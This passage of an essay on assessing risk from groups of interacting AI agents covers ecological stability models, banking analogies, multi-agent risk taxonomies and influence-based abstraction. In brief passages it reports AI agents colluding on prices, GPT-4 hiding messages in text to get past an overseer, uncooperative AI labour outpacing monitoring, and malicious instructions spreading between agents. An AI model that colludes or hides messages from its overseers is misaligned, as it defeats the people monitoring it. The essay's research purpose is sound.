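The couplings between the 41 retailers all increase harm. If some reduced it, their effects would partly offset each other, and a larger group could stay manageable. The best-known result on this comes from the ecologist Robert May, who asked in 1972 whether a large complex system would be stable, that is, return to equilibrium after a small disturbance.

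In May's model, each species would recover from a disturbance at the same rate if it were alone. There are S species, any one of them affects any other with probability C, and the strengths of the effects are random numbers with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, give the condition for stability as

σ√(SC) < d

where d is the rate at which each species recovers alone. May set d to 1. A large system is almost certainly stable on one side of this line and almost certainly unstable on the other. For random effects of this kind, σ√(SC) is also approximately the spectral radius of the couplings, so with d = 1 the series of corrections breaks down at about the same point.

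If the couplings between purchasing agents still had a size of 0.02 but had random signs, so that each was equally likely to increase or reduce losses, the limit would be about 2,500 agents rather than 51 because of the square root.

But real couplings rarely have random signs. Allesina and Tang calculated how the condition changes when the signs come in particular pairs. In their example, a tenth of all pairs interact and the standard deviation of the effects is half of the recovery rate. With random signs, the condition fails once there are 41 species. If every interacting pair is a predator and its prey, so that one gains and the other loses, it fails only at 303. If the two effects in each pair have the same sign, with half of the pairs helping each other and half competing, it fails at 15. If all the effects are positive, a case similar to that of the retailers, the condition depends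 on their sum, which grows with the number of species rather than with its square root.

An assessor therefore has to know which kind of pair the agents form. An auditing agent and the agent it checks are somewhat like predator and prey, because more bad contracts lead to more blocking, which leaves fewer bad contracts. Two purchasing agents that make each other overpay are more like species that help each other grow, except that losses grow instead of populations.

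Ecologists still disagree about how much the structure of real ecosystems contributes to their stability. McCann describes work by Peter Yodzis in which models based on observed feeding relationships were generally more stable than random ones. Allesina and Tang found that predator–prey networks are less stable with a realistic food-web structure than without one. The two findings are compatible because their baselines differ. In Allesina and Tang's simulations, the largest network with at least an even chance of stability had 50 species with random links, 149 or 298 under two models of realistic food webs, and 314 with predator–prey pairs but no further structure.

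Dividing a system into groups also makes it more likely to be stable. In May's example, systems of 12 species with 15% of the possible links are almost never stable when the links are spread at random, but about 35% are stable when the links are confined to three separate groups of four species. This is some support for modelling companies as rooms, although May's groups have no links between them.

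All these conditions concern small disturbances near an equilibrium. Allesina and Tang point out that natural systems are believed to operate far from equilibrium, and the same is probably true of a market in which vendors replace their agents every few months.

### Pressing on one species

An assessor often wants to know about a lasting change, such as an update that makes one agent permanently worse. Ecologists, following Bender, Case and Gilpin (1984), call this a press perturbation and distinguish it from a pulse, a single disturbance after which the system is left to recover. For example, removing some of the fish from a lake once is a pulse, while removing fish every week is a press.

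In the linear model, an assessor can raise bⱼ and keep it there. The effect then spreads through the market until the losses settle. The final change in agent i's loss for each dollar added to bⱼ is the (i, j) entry of (I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Zelnik and colleagues call this the net interaction, as opposed to the direct interaction Aᵢⱼ. It includes every chain of influence from j to i.

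The net interaction can have the opposite sign to the direct one. Yodzis showed in 1988 that ecologists who know interaction strengths only roughly may be unable to predict even whether a species will increase or decrease in the long run.

The retailer could run into the same problem if it made its auditing agent stricter. Suppose one unit of extra strictness directly reduces losses by 0.10. But a third agent, which decides which contracts a person should read, relies on the auditor and sends fewer contracts to people, so its leniency rises by 0.3. Each unit of leniency raises losses by 0.4. The indirect effect is therefore 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and the stricter auditor increases losses by 0.02 overall. If leniency rose by only 0.2, the stricter auditor would reduce losses by 0.02. Few assessors could measure how one agent relies on another accurately enough to distinguish 0.2 from 0.3.

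Novak, Yeakel and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing species interactions to understand press perturbations*, review the matrices that ecologists use for such predictions and conclude that applying them to real communities remains difficult. Taylor, in *The hidden complexity of simple models*, also warns that the variables left out of a model go on changing. An assessor who doesn't know about the third agent would attribute the combined effect to the auditor, and that estimate might be right until someone updated the third agent.

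### Couplings too small to notice

Even if the linear model is correct, an assessor may not be able to find the couplings. Suppose the purchasing agent again signs 50 bad deals in its 10,000 negotiations a year. If a second agent raised that number by 2%, to 51, nobody would notice, because the number varies by about seven from year to year by chance. To detect the effect at two standard errors, the assessor would need about four million negotiations with the second agent and another four million without it.

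Forty interaction effects, each too small to detect in a few thousand negotiations per pair of agents, would together multiply the loss by five. A reasonable tester who ran that many negotiations might find no significant effect and conclude that the agents don't interact.

A small error in measuring the coupling between agents can greatly change the estimated loss when there are many agents. With 41 agents, the loss is about $28,000 if the coupling is 0.016 instead of 0.02, and $250,000 if it is 0.024. With 11 agents, the same uncertainty only moves the loss between $11,900 and $13,200. The perturbation approach is therefore most reliable when the other agents matter least, but it is still useful there because it lets an assessor show that they matter little.

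The assessor could instead estimate the total effect of all forty agents at once. An increase of 80% or more would be easy to see. But the assessor would then need the forty agents, or good substitutes for them, and would already be testing the group.

### Thresholds, and harms that need company

The linear model assumes that doubling a cause doubles its effect, which is false if there is a threshold. Suppose a supplier's ordering system crashes if it receives more than 1,000 orders an hour, and each purchasing agent sends 20 an hour. Tests with up to 50 agents would find no interaction, so every correction based on them would be zero, but adding one more agent would crash the system and stop everyone's orders.

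An assessor who knows about the limit can write it into the model, so the dangerous thresholds are those that nobody knows about. The same problem arises with Simon's gas. Adding corrections to the theory of independent molecules, first for molecules that meet in pairs and then for those that meet in threes, can give good predictions for a fairly dense gas. But these few corrections do not describe the liquid that the gas may condense into under further pressure.

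The other serious failure concerns behaviour that a system cannot show alone. A pricing agent with no competitors cannot collude, so its b for collusion is zero. Ab, AAb and every later term are then zero too. As long as the spectral radius is below 1, the linear model predicts no collusion however large the group is, although pricing algorithms have learned to collude in experiments.

There is a way to repair this. The assessor can add a separate term for each pair of agents, measured by running the two together, and then a term for each group of three:

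harm of the group = single terms + pair terms + triple terms + …

The pair terms would capture collusion between two sellers, or two copies of a purchasing agent both buying the retailer's single consignment of chairs. But a harm can also require three agents. If three agents each hold one part of a password, for example, no two of them can use it. With 41 agents, there are 820 pairs and 10,660 groups of three.

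Adding corrections works only if the terms for larger groups of systems become small, and the terms for single systems can't show whether they do. In some physical systems, no number of corrections is enough. In the standard theory of superconductors, electrons form pairs with a binding energy proportional to e^(−1/g), where g is the strength of the attraction between them. Expanding this in powers of g gives zero for every term. A physicist who started with independent electrons and added corrections for a weak attraction would never find the pairs, even though they form however weak the attraction is.

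### Few examples in AI

Few people, if any, seem to have proposed a method like this for assessing deployed AI systems, with an isolated model, measured couplings and a limit on the error from stopping early. People who write about AI risk more often assume that the couplings are weak, or argue that they aren't, without estimating them.

*Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, a post from a group at Charles University in Prague, states the assumption unusually clearly. The group's core members are Tomáš Gavenčiak and Jan Kulveit, who also co-created the risk map that allowed only one system to matter at a time. An "alignment interface" is the group's term for the boundary between two systems with different goals, such as an AI and its developers, or a company and its government. Most research looks at one interface and treats the problems at the others as "uncoupled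 (or at most weakly coupled)". The group thinks there is a significant chance that these problems interact strongly. For example, an AI that was good at modelling and persuading people would affect politics even if it was narrow and did what its developers wanted.

A commenter on the post replied that the interface between developers and a single AI is vastly more difficult and more lethal than any other. If so, it makes sense to work on that problem first. But the comment only addresses the size of the isolated risk, b. The corrections depend on the couplings in A, which could double even a very large isolated risk.

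The research group EleutherAI has built a quantitative model that comes closer. It divides the AI labour used to develop new AI into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative one. It then tracks how each pool reproduces itself, how the cooperative pool accidentally produces more uncooperative labour, and how well monitoring keeps up. EleutherAI recommends estimating "reproduction numbers" for uncooperative behaviour, which are like r in the example of the retailers. If each case of a behaviour leads to fewer than one further case on average, the behaviour will fade unless something else keeps adding cases.

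EleutherAI solves the equations for both pools together instead of using a perturbation approach, but its model has a similar restriction because it is meant for situations in which the cooperative pool is much larger. EleutherAI treats an uncooperative share above 10% as high risk and regards the model as less informative there, yet its central estimate of that share settles at about 25%. It also says that several of the most important parameters rest on weak proxies.

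Some practical work on groups of agents sorts problems by type instead. A Gradient Institute report has separate entries for cascading failures, communication failures and conformity, among others. Such a list helps an assessor decide which couplings to look for, but it doesn't provide the values for the matrix.

Companies may come closest to the first correction when they judge the risk of a new model relative to what competitors have already released. This means asking how much one more system adds to the total risk if the others stay the same. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* examines such policies and finds that matching a competitor's weaker safeguards leaves the total risk unchanged only under certain conditions. For example, accidents such as harmful health advice probably increase with the number of users, whatever the competitor does. A company may also misjudge a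 competitor's model, because it is very hard to evaluate from outside.

GovAI adds that the practice could erode safety standards even if the conditions hold. Suppose one company relaxes its safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones, and the competitor responds by relaxing its own. The first company's assessment may have been correct on the day it was made, but it assumed the competitor's safeguards would stay the same. The second correction accounts for the competitor's response.

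## The case for assessing the interacting group as a whole

Adding corrections to an isolated model only makes sense if that model is a reasonable starting point, and some people who work on AI risk think it often isn't. They argue that a group of agents can fail because of how the agents respond to each other, even when every agent passes its tests and follows its owner's instructions. They would therefore assess the group first and single agents afterwards. Bank supervisors had much the same argument, and now largely accept that they have to assess the whole system as well as each bank.

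### Safe banks in a fragile system

Supervisors traditionally check that each bank has enough capital, the owners' share of its funding, which absorbs losses first. In *Towards a Macroprudential Framework for Financial Supervision and Regulation?* (2003), Claudio Borio, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, contrasted this "microprudential" approach with a "macroprudential" one that tries to protect the financial system as a whole. A microprudential supervisor can treat market prices as outside a bank's control because one bank is usually too small to move them, although all the banks together do.

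Suppose every bank must have capital worth at least 8% of its assets, and each bank owns $100 million of bonds and has $10 million of capital. If the bonds lose 3% of their value, each bank is left with $97 million of bonds and $7 million of capital, or 7.2%. A bank can get back to 8% by selling $9.5 million of bonds and paying off debt. A supervisor who tested one bank alone would see it take a loss, obey the rule and recover.

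But every bank owns the same bonds and has to follow the same rule. If they all sell a tenth of their bonds at once, and this lowers the price by another 3%, each bank's capital falls to 5.2% of its assets. Each must now sell more than a third of its remaining bonds. If the price again falls in proportion to the sales, it drops by about 11% and every bank becomes insolvent. If the banks had all ignored the rule after the first loss, each would have lost $3 million and survived.

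Jón Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin (2003) call this kind of danger *Endogenous Risk*, because it comes from people's reactions inside the system rather than from an outside shock. They compare it to London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed alarmingly when it opened in June 2000. Pedestrians adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which pushed the bridge further and made more people adjust in the same way. The chance of a thousand people falling into step by coincidence is practically zero, but the bridge's movement made it close to certain that they would.

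Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that markets can become unstable when trading agents all buy or sell at once because they use similar strategies and respond to the same signals. They think this instability could get much worse if a handful of AI models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents.

A retailer might sensibly tell its purchasing agent to order 50% more chairs whenever chairs seem scarce. Suppose 41 retailers do this, and each normally orders 20 chairs a week, or 820 in total, from a factory that can make 1,000. If a false rumour of a shortage makes every agent order 30, the orders total 1,230 and cause a real shortage. Tested alone, each agent would have made its retailer less likely to run out.

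The parallel has limits. Supervisors can inspect a bank's books and have decades of price data, but nobody has anything comparable for purchasing agents. Supervisors also continue to examine banks individually, because a badly run bank can fail on its own. So the history of banking supports adding an assessment of the group but gives no reason to stop assessing its members.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

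Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate. They leave out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system.

Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but fail to act together. To show this, the researchers trained one version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. The specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training, even though each had learned a good rule for its own country. The experiment was small and the model is old, and Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating.

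In this taxonomy, conflict covers any case where agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the rest. Hammond and colleagues cite the GovSim benchmark, in which agents share a lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models on it in 2024, and even the best kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. More recent models may do better, but greater ability doesn't guarantee it, because an agent can also use that ability to take more than its share.

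Agents collude when they cooperate even though people want them to compete, for example by jointly keeping prices high. A supervisor who reads the agents' messages may not catch this. When Motwani and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to hide messages in ordinary text, it got them past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, though this shows only that the model could do so when asked. Agents may also collude without sending any messages, if each learns that cutting its price leads the others to retaliate.

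Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | Only the pricing agent knows what a chair costs to make |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their connections greatly changes the whole group | A price-comparison agent changes its ranking, and thousands of buyers switch supplier in a day |
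| Selection pressures | Training, or people's choice of which agents to keep, favours bad behaviour | Suppliers keep whichever pricing agents bluff best |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to each other in ways that become unpredictable or run out of control | Two pricing agents keep raising their prices in response to each other |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or they can make believable threats | A buyer turns down a good offer because the seller can't prove that it will deliver |
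| Emergent agency | The group has goals or abilities that no member has | Agents that each restock one shop together corner the market in chairs |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents give attackers new methods and targets | A malicious instruction spreads from one supplier's agent to the rest |

The evidence for these factors is uneven. Emergent agency is the only one for which Hammond and colleagues give no case study, and in early 2025 they knew of no example among advanced AI agents.

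Information asymmetries can cause losses even if both agents do their jobs well. Suppose a chair costs the supplier either $40 or $60 to make and is worth either $50 or $70 to the retailer, with all four combinations equally likely. Each agent knows only its own side's figure. The pricing agent names a price, and the purchasing agent accepts or refuses.

If the chair costs $40, the pricing agent can always sell it for $50 and make $10. If it asks for $70, it sells only half the time but makes $30 when it does, an average of $15. A competent pricing agent therefore asks for $70. When the chair is worth only $50 to the retailer, the purchasing agent rightly refuses, and the two sides miss a deal that would have left them $10 better off in total. This happens in a quarter of negotiations and wastes a fifth of the possible gains from trade.

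Testers would find nothing to fix in either agent, and a more capable pricing agent would ask for the same price. Hammond and colleagues argue that failures like this come from incentives rather than a lack of ability, so general progress in AI may not remove them. They suggest giving agents ways to reveal and verify private information, which would change how the agents negotiate without changing their goals.

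Destabilising dynamics can be easier to predict. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon responded to each other's prices until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million. Suppose one chair supplier's agent always charges 1% less than a rival, while the rival's agent charges 25% more because its chairs have better reviews. Each rule is reasonable if the other supplier's price is fixed, but together they multiply the price by about 1.24 (0.99 × 1.25) every round, so a $20 chair costs $168 after ten rounds.

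An assessor who knew that the two agents were responding to each other could work this out from separate tests of each, without simulating the market. Many examples of supposedly emergent behaviour may be predictable in the same way, which would make them a weaker argument for modelling the whole group than they first appear.

### Harm without a culprit

Critch, whose stories of human extinction led to the dispute with Christiano, uses the term "robust agent-agnostic processes" for processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry them out. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the stray catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead at different times without changing where the group ends up.

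Critch told several versions of his production web story. Companies automate their managers first in one version and their engineers first in another. Banks fall behind in the original but automate and keep up in a later version. The ending is always the same, because competition keeps favouring whichever companies produce faster. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept, commented as tkgilbert that roles such as producer and consumer explain the major decisions in these cases better than particular agents do.

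Critch applies the same idea to war. In the example, two countries deter each other by promising total retaliation, and a faulty detection system reports an attack that isn't happening. War starts whether the system retaliates automatically or the people watching the screen follow their orders to retaliate. A better detection system would make this less likely, but so would a less dangerous form of deterrence.

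These are stories, and Critch doesn't estimate how likely they are. But they suggest a test in which an assessor replaces the agents in a simulation one at a time and checks whether the harm comes back.

The chair shortage would pass this test. Replacing any one of the 41 agents with one that always ordered 20 chairs would reduce the total from 1,230 to 1,220, and the factory would still run out. An assessor who measured each agent's contribution to the shortage by checking what would happen without it would therefore get zero every time, and the 41 contributions would add up to no shortage. A company that judges its own model by how much risk it adds to what competitors have already released could make the same mistake.

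Christiano could correctly reply that there would be no shortage if every agent held back when chairs were scarce. Critch accepts that the two views are compatible. Looking at the agents suggests giving each of them better goals, while looking at the process suggests changing the conditions under which they compete. For example, the factory could limit each retailer to 24 chairs a week, for a total of 984. This would prevent the shortage whatever agents the retailers used, without anyone having to persuade 41 companies to retrain them.

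Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes a related argument about how risks build up over time. Most writing about human extinction from AI concerns what she calls decisive risk, an abrupt catastrophe caused by an extremely powerful system. She contrasts this with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions, markets and trust until another event causes a collapse from which humanity can't recover.

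The same pattern can occur on a much smaller scale. Suppose an outage stops all the retailer's AI agents for a week. Five years ago this would have been a nuisance, because human buyers could have placed the orders and the warehouse held a month's stock. Now it would empty the shelves, because the purchasing agent has replaced the buyers, a forecasting agent has cut stock to three days to save money, and competition between pricing agents has driven the nearest supplier out of business.

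A risk model that lists scenarios separately, each with its own probability and severity, could include all four of these events and still underestimate the harm, because adding up their expected losses ignores that the first three make the fourth more severe. The purchasing agent's risk model could record that the buyers had left, but nobody could use it to estimate the harm from an outage without also knowing about the stock and the supplier.

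Kasirzadeh's argument is hard to turn into an assessment because she leaves it to other work to establish where the critical thresholds lie. An assessor who doesn't know how much stock is too little can say that the retailer has become more fragile, but not how close it is to serious trouble. One can also tell a story of slow decline about almost any technology, so an assessor needs to measure something specific, such as how long the retailer could operate without its agents.

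### Mapping and testing the group

An assessment of a group can start with a diagram. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS in Berlin, introduces Agentology, a graphical notation for systems of interacting AI. The retailer's assessor could use one of its structure diagrams to show which agents are connected, including people and companies, which also count as agents in the study. The assessor could then use a process diagram to trace the rumour of a shortage from one agent to the next.

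Darius and colleagues then look for risks by working through scenarios. In an electricity grid that AI agents help to run, trading agents might follow each other and make prices swing, or keep prices high without agreeing to. Interactions between different kinds of agents might also make prices chaotic, or agents might start communicating in ways nobody designed. In a second scenario, about social welfare, agents that develop their own norms could end up implicitly scoring people. They sort the risks into a taxonomy, which helps an assessor decide what to look for, but scenarios alone don't show how likely the risks are.

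*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) offers more help with likelihood. This guide from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, is for a single organisation that controls all the agents involved. It covers arrangements from a central agent that gives tasks to specialist agents to a collaborative swarm, in which many agents work at once and can affect or communicate with each other.

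Even inside one company, agents can work against each other. A purchasing agent told to keep costs down may delay an order, while a warehouse agent told to keep shelves full places a more expensive one elsewhere. The Gradient Institute's guide calls this mixed-motive dynamics. It also warns that agents may act on wrong assumptions about what other agents know or want.

The guide recommends combining several methods and increasing the agents' exposure to real consequences in stages. The retailer could first simulate its agents with invented orders, then let them make recommendations while people still place the orders, and then let them make small purchases. At each stage, it could compare the agents with its human buyers, study the agents' records and have a red team try to make the whole group fail. If different methods point to the same weakness, the assessor has more reason to believe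 it is real.

This covers only part of a risk model. Reid and colleagues leave out the severity of failures because it depends heavily on the company and use, so the retailer would still have to work out what an empty shelf costs.

Critics object that models of whole groups have too many free parameters. To simulate 41 retailers in detail, an assessor needs to know how each agent orders, how quickly it reacts, what it believes about the others and how the factory responds. The assessor could produce almost any result by adjusting enough of these parameters.

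But a model of a group needn't describe every member. The banking example used the banks' holdings, the capital rule and the effect of sales on the price, and left out how each bank made decisions. If a process is agent-agnostic, most details about the agents don't affect the result and the assessor can omit them. The objection is much stronger when the outcome depends on particular agents, because the assessor then has to include those details. Hammond and colleagues suggest simulating a narrow setting with smaller models that imitate advanced agents, because large populations of advanced agents are too expensive to run. The assessor would then have to check the assumption that the smaller models behave enough like the advanced agents.

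Validation is a more serious difficulty. If the purchasing agent conducts 10,000 negotiations a year, the retailer soon learns how often the agent signs a bad deal. But there is only one market, so each year gives only one observation of whether a severe shortage occurred. Even if the annual probability of a severe shortage were 45%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in five years, assuming the years are independent.

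Simulations can be repeated, but they can also mislead. If a single language model plays all forty suppliers, their agreement may only show that they share a blind spot. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that similar agents failing together can look exactly like agents checking each other's work and agreeing. Staged tests help most with failures common enough to appear during a test. For rare ones, an assessor may have to settle for finding out which conditions would make the group unstable, such as extra ordering beyond what the factory could absorb (180 a week in the chair example).

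### Who can act on the result

Another objection is that an assessor may describe a dangerous group without finding anyone who can make it safer. Reid and colleagues' August 2026 framework addresses this by sorting deployments into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that an assessor can assume the agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can change any of them. The retailer's forecasting, purchasing and auditing agents belong to this tier. If they work badly together, the retailer can retrain one, disconnect another or put a person between them. OpenAI had similar control over the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a company that controls every agent may still fail to anticipate what they do together.

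In federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. For example, the retailer and its suppliers might trade on an online marketplace. The retailer can't inspect a supplier's agent, but the marketplace operator can require agents to identify themselves, limit the number of orders and suspend any agent that breaks the rules. The participants may also have conflicting incentives, which create failures that are less likely when one organisation controls everything.

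In open environments, agents deal with each other over public infrastructure that no central authority governs. Any rules come from many separate bodies, and failures can affect a whole population of agents. If the purchasing agent looks for chairs anywhere on the internet, the retailer may not know who runs the agents it deals with or whether the same rumour has reached them all.

Reid and colleagues say who can act on each risk they examine. Where nobody can, they describe the gap for policymakers but don't recommend how to fill it, so the critics are right to that extent.

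An assessment can still be useful to a company that can't fix the group. The retailer can keep its agent off the open internet, or let it deal only with approved suppliers. Neither step would stop a shortage caused by forty other agents, but an assessment that showed the risk of one would give the retailer a reason to keep more stock.

The lack of anyone able to act can also be temporary. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments set up bodies to protect the stability of whole financial systems. One of these, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, can make banks build up extra capital in good times and lift this requirement in bad ones. It lifted the requirement in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, so that banks could absorb losses without cutting lending. No regulator seems to have a similar power over AI agents. The European Commission's AI Office can demand corrections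 from the provider of a general-purpose model, but in the chair shortage, correcting a model that only one of the 41 retailers used would have made no difference.

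## When theory permits leaving another agent out

A retailer that wants to assess its purchasing agent alone needs a reason to think the supplier's pricing agent doesn't matter. An impression that the two are weakly coupled isn't enough, since couplings too small to notice can still add up. Researchers in game theory and AI planning have proved that in some situations an analyst can drop another agent, or replace it with a few numbers, and make no error or only a limited one. But their proofs are about making good decisions, so an assessor can't apply them to harm without further argument.

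### A diagram of who knows what

Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, draw a situation with several agents as shapes joined by arrows. A rectangle is a decision, an oval is something left to chance, and a diamond is an agent's utility, meaning how well things turn out for it. An arrow into a rectangle shows what the agent sees before it decides. An arrow into an oval or a diamond shows what affects that chance outcome or utility.

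An agent's decision rule specifies its choice for each observation it might make. For example, "accept any quote below $60" is a decision rule, while accepting today's $50 quote is a single choice. One decision strategically relies on another if changing the rule for the second can change which rule is best for the first.

Koller and Milch found a way to check for this from the arrows alone. To see whether the purchasing decision relies on the pricing decision, the analyst adds an imaginary oval for the pricing agent's rule, with an arrow into the pricing decision. The analyst then looks for an open path from the oval to anything that determines the purchasing agent's utility, given what the purchasing agent sees and chooses.

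A path is normally closed if it runs through something the agent already knows. The exception is where two arrows on the path point at the same thing. That part of the path stays closed until the agent knows the thing, or something it affects. For example, rain and a sprinkler can each make a lawn wet. Even if they are unrelated, once you know that the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain more likely.

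### One quote, with and without a signal

Suppose the pricing agent makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer for each batch of chairs. The diagram has rectangles for the quote and the purchasing agent's answer, and an oval for the quality of the batch. An arrow runs from the quote to the answer. Arrows run to the retailer's diamond from the quote, the answer and the quality, and to the supplier's diamond from the quote and the answer.

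In the first case, the pricing agent knows nothing about the quality, so no arrow runs from the quality to the quote. The pricing rule can then affect the retailer only through the quote, which the purchasing agent sees. Every path is therefore closed, and the best purchasing rule does not depend on the pricing rule. If a sound chair is worth $70, a faulty one is worth $20 and one batch in five is faulty, a chair is worth $60 on average. The best rule is to accept any quote below $60, whether the pricing agent quotes high, low or at random. An assessor could work this out with a printed price list in place of the pricing agent.

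If the pricing agent instead inspects the batch before it quotes, the diagram gains an arrow from the quality to the quote, so two arrows meet at the quote. Because the purchasing agent knows the quote, this opens a path from the pricing rule through the quote and the quality to the retailer's utility. The answer now relies on the pricing rule because the price carries information about the quality.

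Suppose the quote is $50. If the pricing agent asks $50 for every batch, the retailer gains an average of $10 a chair by accepting. If the pricing agent asks $65 for sound batches and $50 for faulty ones, the retailer loses $30 a chair by accepting. The purchasing agent sees the same quote in both cases, so it can't choose well without knowing how the pricing agent sets its prices.

The quote depends on the purchasing agent's rule in both versions, because the pricing agent must name a price before the purchasing agent responds. The supplier's assessor may therefore need to model the retailer's agent even when the retailer's assessor can ignore the supplier's agent.

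The retailer loses its advantage if the purchasing agent can make a counter-offer and receive a second quote, because the best counter-offer then depends on how the pricing agent would respond, even if nobody knows anything about quality. So under this test, the retailer doesn't need to model a supplier that posts fixed prices, but it does need to model one whose agent haggles.

### Forty suppliers and a road

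If the test finds no open path, the first decision doesn't rely on the second, whatever the probabilities and payoffs are. If it finds one, the first decision relies on the second for some probabilities and payoffs, though perhaps not the real ones. So if the diagram is correct, the test may keep an agent in the model unnecessarily, but it won't wrongly leave one out. The test also doesn't measure how much a decision relies on another, so it treats a signal that changes the best choice once in a million deals the same as one that changes it every time.

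Koller and Milch prove that if a decision doesn't rely on any one of forty other decisions, it doesn't rely on the forty as a group. An assessor therefore needs only forty tests, rather than one for each of about a trillion combinations of suppliers. This does not contradict the earlier example in which forty tiny couplings multiplied a loss by five, because those couplings were not zero.

For agents that fail the test, the analyst can draw a relevance graph, with an arrow from each decision to every decision it relies on. The analyst has to solve decisions together if they rely on each other, directly or through other decisions, but can solve the resulting groups one after another.

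In Koller and Milch's example, a road is being built from north to south, and landowners on both sides decide what to build as it reaches them. Each cares about the neighbouring plots and can see what stands immediately to the north. The decisions can be grouped into pairs, one for each two owners who face each other across the road. With only four owners, a standard method would need a table of about 4.7 × 10²⁷ entries. By solving one pair at a time, Koller and Milch handled 34 owners in under an hour and a half.

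An assessor could use the graph to identify which agents belong in the same model. This is more precise than going by which agents seem to communicate a lot, because agents' decisions can depend on each other even if the agents never communicate.

*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) extends this kind of test beyond decisions to ovals and diamonds, so the retailer can also find out whether it needs to know facts such as the proportion of faulty batches.

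### Replacing an agent with a few probabilities

Even if the pricing agent matters, the assessor may not need to model all of it. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) gives the example of a waiter who needs to know how long the food will take but not how the cook prepares it. The paper's method, influence-based abstraction, replaces another agent with a probability distribution over the few variables through which it acts.

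*Influence-Based Policy Abstraction for Weakly-Coupled Dec-POMDPs* (Witwicki and Durfee, 2010) shows how little one agent may need to know about another. In its example, one rover may prepare a site that a second rover wants to visit. The first rover has many other places to go, so it has a great many possible policies, or complete plans for what to do in every situation. But it can prepare this site only between hours three and four, so the second rover needs only the probability that the site is ready at hour four. If the first rover could prepare the site at any time, the second would need one probability for each hour. If bad weather in the morning made preparation less likely in the afternoon, the probabilities would also have to depend on the weather.

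The number of probabilities needed to represent another agent depends on how the agents affect each other, not on how complicated that agent is. A pricing agent might run on a very large language model and serve a thousand customers, but if it affects a retailer only by delivering on time or late, the retailer can represent it with one probability, that of a late delivery.

In the perturbation approach, "weakly coupled" meant that each effect had to be small, but here it means that effects arrive through few variables, even if those effects are huge. Witwicki and Durfee observe in *Towards a Unifying Characterization for Quantifying Weak Coupling in Dec-POMDPs* that researchers had used the term as a qualitative label for a mixed collection of properties.

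Oliehoek and colleagues prove that the replacement can be exact for a very general class of problems. Let x be the current state of everything in the retailer's own model, a the purchasing agent's action and x′ the next state. Let u be the variables through which the outside world acts, such as whether the supplier ships on time. Then

P(x′ | x, a, D) = Σᵤ P(x′ | x, a, u) × I(u | D)

where I is the influence, the probability of each value of u, and D is whatever part of the retailer's own history helps to predict u. If the supplier ships late to customers who often cancel, for example, D has to include the retailer's past cancellations. Replaying last year's deliveries would leave D out. With the right D, the purchasing agent can plan as well as if it had a model of the whole market.

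Many policies can have the same influence, which makes the method useful for planning. In Witwicki and Durfee's test on ten random problems with four agents each, planning around the agents' influences improved the result by 22.7% over letting each agent plan alone. Searching the possible probabilities in steps of 0.1 still gave a 21.6% improvement and took about 209 seconds on average instead of 3,832. Their experiments with two agents suggest that the method saves less time when the agents are tightly coupled.

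However, D can grow quickly. If it contains ten yes-or-no events, such as whether the retailer cancelled each of its last ten orders, there are 1,024 possible histories, each with its own probabilities, and with thirty events there are over a billion. Oliehoek and colleagues warn that computing the influence exactly is intractable in general. The computation also requires the other agents' policies, so an assessor may need to know the pricing agent very well before leaving it out.

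### How much a wrong probability can cost

In practice, the retailer would estimate the influence from its records and get it slightly wrong. Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, limit the damage. If an agent plans as well as possible with an approximate influence Î instead of the true influence I, its loss compared with the best possible plan is at most

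2h²|R| × max‖I − Î‖₁

Here h is the number of steps in the plan and |R| is the largest gain or loss in one step. The last factor is the largest distance between the two distributions at any time and after any possible history, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all values of u.

Suppose the true probability of a late delivery is 10% and the retailer estimates 11%. Its estimate for on-time delivery is then also off by one percentage point, and the two errors add up to a distance of 0.02. If each step can gain or lose at most $100, the bound is as follows.

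| Steps in the plan | Bound on the loss | Largest loss possible anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $100 | $1,000 |
| 10 | $400 | $2,000 |
| 50 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 100 | $40,000 | $20,000 |

The last column is the gap between gaining $100 at every step and losing $100 at every step. This gap grows in proportion to the number of steps, h, but the bound grows with h², so the bound is useful only if the distance is below 1/h. For a plan of 50 weekly orders, an error of one percentage point is enough to make the bound useless.

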